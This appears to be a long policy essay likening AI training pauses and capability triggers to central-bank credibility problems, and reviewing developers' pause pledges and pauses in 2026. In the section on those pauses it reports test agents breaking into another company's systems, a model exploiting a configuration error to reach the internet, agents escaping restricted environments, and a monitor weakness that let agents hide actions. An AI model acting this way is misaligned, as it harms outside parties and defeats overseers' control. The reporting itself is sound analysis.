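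A central bank that allows too much inflation can usually bring it down later, though this causes a recession. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control over superintelligence as unlike ordinary harms because it would be global and irreversible. In the two-state model, that difference is not enough by itself to justify a strict rule, because A learns the benefit of halting before it decides and so halts in the most dangerous cases with or without a rule. The rule changes A's behaviour only in the 40% of cases where A sees a benefit below 4.

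Irreversible harm therefore supports the rule only if A sometimes misjudges those cases. Suppose that in one out of fifty of them, continuing would cause a loss of 100 that A did not foresee. The expected loss from discretion is 0.4 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.8, which equals what A loses in flexibility under the rule, so the rule would do no worse than discretion even if B's restraint were worth nothing. This is closer to Friedman's argument, which rested on officials' mistakes, than to Kydland and Prescott's. Nobody knows how often a government would make such a mistake, though one that badly wants to continue will probably make it more often. Halting may also do lasting damage, since a leading state that halts unnecessarily may never regain its lead.

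### The promise to start again

Most proposed halts are temporary, so they include a promise about how they will end. Central bankers faced a similar problem in Japan in the 1990s, when interest rates were close to zero and the economy was still in a slump. A central bank in this position cannot cut its rate much further, but it can still make borrowing cheaper in real terms by getting people to expect inflation. If the interest rate is zero and prices rise by 3% a year, borrowers repay their loans in money that has lost value.

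The hard part is getting people to expect the inflation. According to Krugman (1998), markets believe that the central bank will go back to stable prices as soon as it can, so they treat any expansion of money as temporary. For the expansion to work, the bank must "credibly promise to be irresponsible". The bank is tempted to create less inflation than it promised, the reverse of the temptation in Barro and Gordon's model. Krugman (2021), in *Its baaack*, described the remedy as a shift in the central bank's objectives, which is hard for an institution that has spent years building a reputation for disliking inflation.

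*The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy* (Eggertsson and Woodford, 2003) models the problem formally. In the model, even unconventional asset purchases have no effect if people expect the bank to set future policy without regard to the past. A credible commitment to take the past into account removes most of the harm. Their follow-up paper explains that the best policy stays loose for a while after the original trouble has passed, even though the bank would by then prefer to tighten.

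A halt may need a promise of the same kind. Suppose safety researchers need five years, and B will hold back only if it expects A to stay halted for all five. In the fourth year the tests look reassuring, and A is tempted to resume early. Companies and investors in A may have the opposite worry, that officials will never permit a restart because they get more blame for accidents than for delays. These companies and investors may therefore fight the halt from the beginning. Anything A does to reassure B that the halt will last is likely to make A's own companies more nervous.

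A may also need to threaten to restart if it catches B cheating. Gan works out when this threat is believable. A will restart only if the strategic control it recovers is worth more than the extra development cost and the extra risk. In the baseline example, the recovered control is worth 1.2 and the added cost and risk come to 0.8, so A restarts. That example assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race. If the risk were above about 53% and everything else stayed the same, A would rather fall behind than join the race. B would know this, so the same danger that makes a halt attractive can make the threat to restart unbelievable.

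The threat also has to work faster as the halt goes on. Gan starts with a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Computing power keeps growing during such a pause, so a country that begins to cheat later catches up faster. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind. If it cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, but if it waits two years, it needs less than six, even though the visible gap between the two countries is the same on both dates.

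In *Rethinking Japan*, Krugman questioned part of his earlier advice to Japan because it had assumed that normal conditions would return some day. If they never do, even a credible promise about what the central bank will do once they return might achieve nothing. A government that promises to resume AI development once it is safe faces the same difficulty. If companies expect no one to pass the safety test, they will regard the halt as permanent, even if the government sincerely intends to keep its promise.

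### Halting now or promising to halt later

Supporters of a halt disagree about when it should start, and have debated this at length on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites that many people who work on AI safety read. Some want to halt as soon as possible, while others would agree now to halt later, when AI is more capable. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes an early version of the second idea, in which all frontier developers pause certain work when tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

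The main argument for waiting is that a later halt would be more useful, because better AI could help with safety research. The researcher Tom Davidson thinks a pause shortly after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. Another argument is that pausing early could damage credibility. Holden Karnofsky, who disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, warned in *We're not ready* that people might look back on an early pause as a false alarm, which could lead to faster progress and a fiercer race.

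Katja Grace answered these arguments in June 2026 in *AI pause the case for ASAP*. She wrote that nobody can stop development at the precise moment when stopping becomes important, and that it would be far too late to begin once everyone is confident that the models are dangerous. She also wrote that the machinery built for one pause would make the next one easier. She added that the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would become more active if it saw institutions change the course of the technology.

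Readers of her post on LessWrong questioned whether one pause would make the next one easier. One pointed to the pandemic, after which opponents of restrictions had several years to organise. Another thought an early pause was about as likely to raise the chance of a later one as to lower it, since a halt that let China catch up while doing little for safety might discredit the idea. Others saw recent American controls on a new model as a sign that a government can act quickly at home, though they expected an arrangement with China to take longer. Nobody could cite an earlier halt of frontier AI, so both sides argued from analogies.

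Dickens (2026) added in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that the temptation to keep developing AI grows as it becomes more capable. AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled people would be enormously valuable, and its developers would lobby hard against a halt. It would also speed up research on more powerful AI, perhaps until someone in a garage could do what once took a team of PhDs, which would make a halt harder to enforce. Dickens admits that unemployment might turn the public against AI so strongly that halting becomes easier, and he hopes it will.

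In the two-state model, Dickens predicts that the temptation will grow from 2 today to 4 later, which would lower the chance of a halt under discretion from 80% to 60%. But Davidson argues that the benefit of halting grows too. If a halt today brought only between 0 and 5, A would give in to a temptation of 2 in 40% of cases, and its promise would be no more believable than the later one. Which promise is more believable depends on whether the temptation or the benefit grows faster, and none of these writers has tried to measure that.

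A halt that waits for test results might also come too late. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's debate series on whether to push for a pause compared this approach to walking up to the edge of an abyss in "thick mist" and planning to stop at the last moment. Nobody knows in advance which capabilities will prove disastrous, and a disaster might happen before anyone runs the tests.

Halting now would remove this risk. B could check whether A's known data centres had stopped training, so A would not have to convince B that it will halt later. A would still have to convince B that the halt will last, and convince its own companies that it will end. One reader of *AI pause the case for ASAP* reported that the instructor of an AI safety course opposed a pause partly because nobody had explained what would lift it. A promise to halt later leaves more time to write the conditions for lifting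 the halt, but it gives developers a reason to train as much as they can before the halt begins.

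## Reputation, and how AI developers have kept their pause promises

State A in the two-state model decides only once. Most governments and companies make promises repeatedly, and one that breaks a promise will find it harder to convince others the next time. Economists have worked out when this is enough to make a policymaker keep its promises without a rule. AI developers provide a small test of the idea, because several have promised since 2023 to pause under certain conditions, and some have paused.

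### Trust that a central bank can lose

*Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon's second paper of 1983, models a central bank that chooses inflation every year. People believe the bank's promise if it kept its word the year before. If it breaks its promise, they expect the high inflation that discretion produces for one year, then trust it again.

In the earlier numerical example, the bank's loss was 2 if it kept a promise of zero inflation that people believed, 1 if it broke the promise, and 4 if people expected 2%. Breaking the promise therefore lowers the bank's loss by 1 this year and raises it by 2 next year. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight the bank gives to next year compared with this year. The bank keeps its promise without outside enforcement if 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.5.

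Barro and Gordon's own version is less favourable. The benefit of surprise inflation there rises in proportion to the surprise, and a year of mistrust costs exactly as much as breaking a promise of zero inflation gains. Since next year counts for less than this year, the bank would always break that promise. It can still keep an easier one. The lowest inflation it can credibly promise is

π* = π_d × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ),

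where π_d is inflation under discretion. If π_d is 10% and δ is 0.9, the bank can credibly promise about 0.5%. If δ is only 0.5, the best it can do is 3.3%. The temptation grows with how much the promise demands, so a reputation may support a modest promise and fail to support the ideal one.

It is not obvious why people would punish the bank for one year, or at all, since no wage-setter gains by doing so. If everyone expected the bank to behave as it does under discretion, it would, and people would never come to trust it.

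The argument also fails if the bank's final year is known in advance. In that year the bank has no future trust to protect, so it creates surprise inflation. People foresee this and expect high inflation that year whatever the bank did before, so the bank has no reason to keep inflation low the year before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

### Imitating a tougher central bank

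In *Inflation and Reputation* (1985), David Backus and John Driffill got around the problem of the final year by adapting David Kreps and Robert Wilson's work on how a chain of shops deters competitors. In their model, a central banker is either tough and never creates inflation, or soft and feels the usual temptation to create it. The public cannot tell which kind it has.

A soft central banker has reason to act tough, because a single burst of surprise inflation would reveal the banker as soft, and people would expect high inflation for the rest of the term. With many years left, the soft banker always imitates the tough one. Later the soft banker starts to gamble, keeping the promise of low inflation in some years and breaking it in others, and in the last year always breaks it. If the term is long enough, even a small suspicion that the banker is tough can keep inflation low for most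 of it.

How much the public learns from a kept promise depends on how likely a soft banker was to keep it. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the banker is tough. If a soft banker would also have kept the promise for certain, a year of low inflation teaches them nothing and their estimate stays at 20%. If a soft banker would have kept it only half the time, the estimate rises to

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

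and a second such year brings it to 1/2. People learn most when the promise is hard to keep.

### If the race may end

An AI developer, or a state, can make the same calculation about a promise to halt. Suppose that it gains G by breaking the promise and then loses cooperation worth v in every later period, because others never trust it again. It keeps the promise if

G ≤ vδ/(1 − δ).

With G = 4 and v = 1, δ must be at least 0.8 for the promise to be kept, assuming that mistrust after a breach is permanent. If mistrust is temporary and δ is 0.9, it must last at least six periods to deter a breach. If it lasts only one period, a gain of 4 outweighs the loss of trust at any δ.

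The discount factor also has to reflect the chance that later periods won't matter. If there is a 40% chance each period that one side wins the race for good, even a perfectly patient developer can weight the next period at only 0.6. All future cooperation is then worth 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, far less than the 4 the developer could get now by breaking its promise. At a 20% chance, future cooperation is worth exactly 4, and at 10% it is worth 9. Reputation can therefore restrain developers who expect a long rivalry, but developers who expect a winner within two or three periods have little reason to protect their reputations.

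Nobody knows this chance, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found some reason to think it is rising. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI itself. If the race ends at some level of capability, faster progress brings the end closer. If the companies instead go on competing for decades, as carmakers do, their reputations may matter a good deal.

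A developer also needs someone whose trust is worth keeping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that many of the thousands of people the company has hired joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and claims that those companies then take a much greater interest in the practice. This gives v a concrete meaning for at least one company. It's less clear how many of those employees would leave over a broken promise, particularly if the alternative were a rival that had never made one.

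### Written promises from 2023 to early 2026

Anthropic published the first pledge of this kind in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stronger protections at each higher level. The company said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic would run the tests, judge its own protections and decide when to resume training. The pledge required little of the company at the time, because its models were still at ASL-2.

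The policy contained a second promise that outsiders could check more easily. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company's promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic would thus know the requirements for the next level before it had a commercial reason to make them lenient.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company was to choose the thresholds and assess its own models, so it would also decide when it had to stop and when it could resume. The companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders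 could check little beyond whether a company had published its framework, and the text set no penalty for breaking the commitments.

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy, redefining its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as sets of safeguards and removing the promise to define ASL-4 in advance. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections after its tests could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. When Obsolete asked about the missing promise, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The new policy did not contain the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise had also covered. A document of tracked edits showed the change, but the main version history did not draw attention to it.

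Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, gave the best defence of such revisions in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), where he compared these commitments to the first version of a software product. He argued that mature methods could take decades to develop, so companies should try something rough, see what goes wrong and improve it. He suggested that critics pay less attention to rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually settle the open questions.

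That is a sensible way to write engineering standards, and some of the 2023 text was probably unworkable. But reputation can't easily enforce a text that everyone expects to change, because people learn little about the company from a change and can't point to a clear breach that would justify withdrawing trust.

OpenAI reserved the right to change its promise. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models with a High level of dangerous capability. Models at the Critical level need them during development too, which could mean stopping a training run. But if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and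 keep its safeguards at a more protective level. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause on rivals, but the clause is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. In repeated games, the threat to stop cooperating if others stop can keep everyone cooperating. However, OpenAI itself judges whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether its own remain better, and outsiders can check only the public admission. If every company adopted such a clause, all their standards would depend partly on the least careful developer. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) were even more critical of the framework as a whole in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

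Anthropic gave up its original pause pledge in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also pointed out that tests for dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results and that governments had been slow to act. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

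Transformer, a publication about AI policy, saw this as the end of voluntary pauses. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument fits state B of the two-state model, where holding back alone means a loss of 9. The company may well be right about its own situation. But a promise that applies only to a clear leader is weakest in a close race, which is when others most want to know whether the company would stop. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it is up to Anthropic to judge whether a few months is a significant lead.

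### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to models OpenAI intended to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It had early evidence that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, chief executive Sam Altman presented the pause as consistent with a commitment to intervene when capabilities began to advance faster than safety work.

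OpenAI made sacrifices to pause its training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists substantial engineering work, significant costs and delays to frontier research, and a monitoring system that adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors. The pause also gave rivals time, a contrast PYMNTS drew in its headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough, and it started the large run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

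Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training over the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences, and they found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. After repairs, it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

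On 23 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had ended the pause and resumed training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not verified the fixes.

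OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes the September pause as a real competitive sacrifice that the company made without knowing what standards its rivals applied. OpenAI's list of releases shows that it still launched products twice during the eleven-day pause: GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. Sol is the company's cheaper line of models for everyday work.

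The day before that second launch, OpenAI called off the October release of its next flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within the scope and authority it was given. Calling off the release cost OpenAI more than a short break in training would have, since it had already paid to develop the model and could have earned money from it. Outsiders had to rely on the company's account of the tests.

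Other products followed in October, and OpenAI launched its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). OpenAI claimed that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Like GPT-6 Astra, it met the Critical threshold for hacking, and OpenAI released it with tighter safeguards. If we count it as the replacement for the cancelled model, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned. OpenAI itself decided whether the cancelled model and GPT-6.2 Astra were ready.

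Anthropic may have made its largest sacrifice earlier. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. That would be a larger loss than any of the training pauses caused, though a developer can still use a model internally while withholding it from customers.

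On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are so close together. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, build restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and begin moving over 100 more employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

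Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or will see the day training starts, but still believes that the company moved something. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Securities law thus provided a check that no AI regulator did, but only on whether the company told the truth about the delay, and it gave nobody a say in its length.

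The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would do no harm or would even help. The prospectus had already disclosed the delay, and an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy.

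Anthropic also announced that day that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and the company has said it may lengthen the wait over time. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* notes that he recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one he recommends. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work, and a project that makes a model more reliable could easily count as either safety or capability research.

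An outside evaluator working inside the company could check restrictions of this kind. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. By then, METR had begun a review inside Anthropic that ran until late October. But Tech Trenches reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the November essay on his blog thezvi, praised the promise of access but thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully kept it. The companies have trade secrets to protect, and full access is expensive and inconvenient.

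### Restraint or imitation

A sympathetic observer could argue that developers showed more restraint in 2026 than their written promises required. OpenAI stopped training twice and cancelled a flagship release. Anthropic withheld a valuable model and then delayed the next one, months after it had dropped its pledge to pause. In this respect the developers resemble the central banker McCallum and Blinder describe, who behaves well without a rule. On this reading, the revisions removed promises that made little sense and did not make developers less cautious.

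A sceptical observer would conclude from the timing that the companies kept their promises while they required little, and changed them as their models approached the point where the promises would have mattered. Anthropic removed its promise to define ASL-4 about seven months before it released a model with ASL-3 protections. It dropped the pause pledge in February 2026, the month in which, by Amodei's account, it began to hold back Mythos. Its next pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same.

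The dates alone cannot show whether a developer revised a promise because it was tempted or because it had learned something, just as inflation figures could not show whether the Fed had been tempted or mistaken. Developers learn most about a safety rule when their models get close to triggering it, which is also when the rule starts to hold them back. Honest learning should sometimes reveal that a promise was too weak, so it would help to know whether a company's revisions go in both directions. Anthropic did raise the standards it must meet before its next training run. But it sets those standards and can lower them again, whereas the promise it dropped had let outsiders know in advance when it would pause.

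The pauses are evidence of commitment only to the extent that an uncommitted developer would not have taken them. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% belief that a developer would halt even if it lost a great deal by doing so. A six-week delay also protects the developer's models from theft, which any company would want, so perhaps nine in ten uncommitted developers would have accepted it. The observer's belief then rises from 20% to just under 22%. If only a quarter of them would have accepted it, the belief rises to 50%. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic's admirers and its critics is about which of these fractions is closer to the truth. OpenAI's pauses have the same weakness as evidence, because a company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has strong reasons to stop them regardless of any commitment.

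The delays were also short. The longest reported pause in training lasted six weeks or more, between November and January, while a halt for safety research might have to last five years. Barro and Gordon's result about modest promises applies here, because a reputation valuable enough to make a developer keep a promise to delay for six weeks may be far from valuable enough to make it keep a promise to halt and give up the lead.

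The leaders of both companies have said they would go further if they had to. Amodei regards a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asks other developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches objects that OpenAI's statement contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Amodei's promise does include a condition for stopping, but Anthropic itself judges whether that condition is met. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why the company would notice in time that it was wrong, or why it would then stop, so a rival deciding whether to hold back its own training would have to guess whether Anthropic would do either.

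## Formulas that set policy: the Taylor rule and capability triggers

A published formula for when to stop would remove some of the guesswork, because anyone with the right numbers could work out what a developer had promised to do. Central banks have tried several formulas, and their experience shows that the results depend heavily on the numbers used.

### The Taylor rule

The best known comes from the Stanford economist John Taylor, who proposed it in *Discretion versus Policy Rules in Practice* (1993):

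interest rate = inflation + 0.5 × (output gap) + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2.

All quantities are in per cent. The output gap is how far output is above its normal level, so it is negative in a slump. Suppose prices have risen by 4% over the past year and output is 1% above normal. The rule then gives an interest rate of 4 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 7.5%. If inflation were 2% and output normal, it would give 4%, or 2% after inflation.

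Inflation appears twice in the formula, so when it rises by one point, the interest rate rises by one and a half points. A central bank that raised its rate by less than inflation rose would reduce the real cost of borrowing while inflation was rising.

In the earlier terminology this is a contingent rule, though a very short one. Taylor showed that it closely matched the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992, but he offered it to policymakers as a guide and did not want them to follow it mechanically. For example, the Fed supplied extra money to calm the banks after the stock market crash of October 1987, and the formula would not have called for this because it doesn't include stock prices. A committee that consults the rule at every meeting will at least notice when it departs from the rule and have to think of a reason, but if officials may set the rule aside, they will still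 be tempted to do so.

Republicans in the House of Representatives later tried to give the formula some legal force. Two bills, the FORM Act of 2015 and the Financial CHOICE Act of 2017, would have made the Fed send Congress a rule for its interest rate within 48 hours of each policy meeting. It would also have had to explain any difference between its rule and a "reference policy rule", which was Taylor's formula with his numbers. Congress's auditors would have checked whether the Fed complied. Even the formula's supporters in Congress did not propose to let it set the interest rate, since the Fed could have chosen a different rule and departed from whichever rule it chose when markets changed. The House passed both bills, but the Senate passed neither.

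### The output gap that officials could see

Economists cannot observe the normal level of output, so they estimate it from past trends and revise the estimate for years as new data arrive. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), Athanasios Orphanides showed that the Taylor rule produces considerably different interest rates with the figures Fed officials had when they made their decisions than with the revised ones. He and Simon van Norden found in 2002 that revisions to the American output gap were about as large as the gap itself.

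The errors were especially bad in the 1970s. Productivity growth had slowed, but officials did not know it yet, so they thought the economy could produce much more than it could. If inflation is 4% and officials believe output is 5% below normal when it is actually 1% above, the rule gives 4 − 2.5 + 1 + 2 = 4.5%, when it should give 7.5%. A central bank could follow the formula exactly and still add to inflation. On Orphanides's account, the Taylor rule would not have prevented the Fed's mistakes in that decade.

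An uncertain input also leaves room for discretion, because an official who wants a lower interest rate can argue for a larger estimate of the slump without breaking the rule. One remedy is to give a badly measured number less weight, which makes the formula safer but less responsive when the number is right.

### Money targets and Goodhart's law

Friedman's rule did not depend on the output gap, only on the quantity of money. Several central banks adopted targets for money growth in the 1970s, but the targets stopped working around 1980.

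In the United States, velocity had risen by about 3% a year for three decades, steadily enough that the growth of money was a fair guide to the growth of spending. The Fed made money growth the focus of its policy in October 1979. Then velocity fell, partly because banks nationwide had begun to offer checking accounts that paid interest, and people kept more money in them. If the Fed had kept to its targets, it would have squeezed spending far more than it intended. It largely gave them up in 1982.

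Britain missed its money target for a different reason. The government announced in 1980 that a broad measure of money would grow by 7–11%, but it grew by nearly 20%. Until that June, a scheme nicknamed the corset had penalised banks whose deposits grew too fast, so the banks had arranged loans through channels that the money figures did not cover. When the government abolished the scheme, this business returned to their books and the figures jumped. Policy looked much too loose by this measure, even though interest rates were very high, unemployment was climbing, and inflation was about to fall from 18% in 1980 to less than 5% in 1983.

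Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, had already observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials put pressure on it to control something. This is Goodhart's law, and the British banks are a pure case of it, because the corset itself gave them a reason to hide their lending. The American target failed partly because of ordinary drift, which would have spoiled it even if nobody had tried to evade it. A trigger for halting AI development could fail for either reason.

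### Compute, task length and capability scores

Training compute resembles the quantity of money in that inspectors can count it, but it is only a proxy for what matters. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models whose developers have extra duties, but crossing it does not require a developer to stop training.

The counterpart of velocity is efficiency, the capability a developer gets from each operation. Suppose efficiency doubles every year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit produces a model that would have needed eight times the limit at the start. A fixed cap therefore lets capability keep growing, and holding capability still would require a treaty to lower the cap every year by an amount nobody knows in advance. Goodhart's law makes this worse, because developers facing a limit on training have more reason to improve efficiency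 and to use computation where the limit does not apply, for instance by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers.

Task length is closer to what people fear. METR rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The trigger in the earlier hypothetical, a month-long research project, was of this kind. But the result depends on choices that a treaty would have to settle. One is the required success rate, since a model that succeeds half the time on day-long tasks may succeed 80% of the time only on much shorter ones. Another is how to count a run in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Month-long tasks are also expensive to write and to time with human volunteers, so a test will probably contain few tasks of the length that matters most.

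A composite index pools the results of many tests, which makes it harder to distort by training for any one of them, but it still has a margin of error. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes such an index with a range of uncertainty around most scores. If a treaty had set the trigger at 156, it would be unclear whether a model whose range included 156 had reached it.

| Model | Released | Score | Range |
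|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | from 156.1 |

The December model may have met the trigger, the February model met it on the central estimate, and the March model is the first whose whole range lies above the threshold. The December and March models are twelve weeks apart, twice the training delay that Amodei called very substantial, so a leading state and its rival would each have good reason to argue for a different date.

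The way a test is set up can matter even more than its statistical error. Suppose a model scores 60% with the software evaluators use for every company, and 95% with software its developer designed for it. Whether the model met an 80% trigger would then depend on the choice of software, which looks like a technical detail. The higher score would presumably better reflect what the model can do in its developer's hands, but the lower one would be easier to compare across companies.

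### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested another measure, perplexity. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Reuters reported that Altman backed the idea and called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Log-perplexity measures how surprised the model is, on average, by the token that actually comes next:

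log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N],

where N is the number of tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the correct ones. Lower is better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics consistently at around 0.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, these scores mean that the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

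Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability reaches a half, but says he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The plan covers when to stop and when to go on, which many proposals for a halt leave vague. But the formula is still incomplete. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

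Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, since a developer's score improves when it finds a more efficient way to train, even if it uses no more chips. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in a discussion that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

The first objection was that companies' scores are not comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 100. If one company divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 150, their models score 0.80 and 0.67, and the second has already passed through Pachocki's window. An unadjusted limit would therefore bind Anthropic before OpenAI.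 OpenAI employees quickly replied that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment was not hard. Dividing by the number of characters would indeed fix most of the problem. Davidmanheim was more concerned with good faith, and argued that a fair proposal should not leave the other side to explain why it needs adjusting.

The choice of text looks harder to standardize. OpenAI measured its models on a snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training. No outsider can repeat that measurement, and if OpenAI published the code, developers could train on it and spoil the test. A common standard would need text that no company had seen and that every company trusted.

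Pachocki himself listed further weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* sets out. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and as models approach it, small improvements will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence, so a limit becomes less exact where it matters most. The measure also ignores everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz noticed how much this leaves out. In OpenAI's own figures there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable because it had learned to reason at length. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would hardly have registered those three years of progress. (He also passed on a worry of the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, which he doubted himself.)

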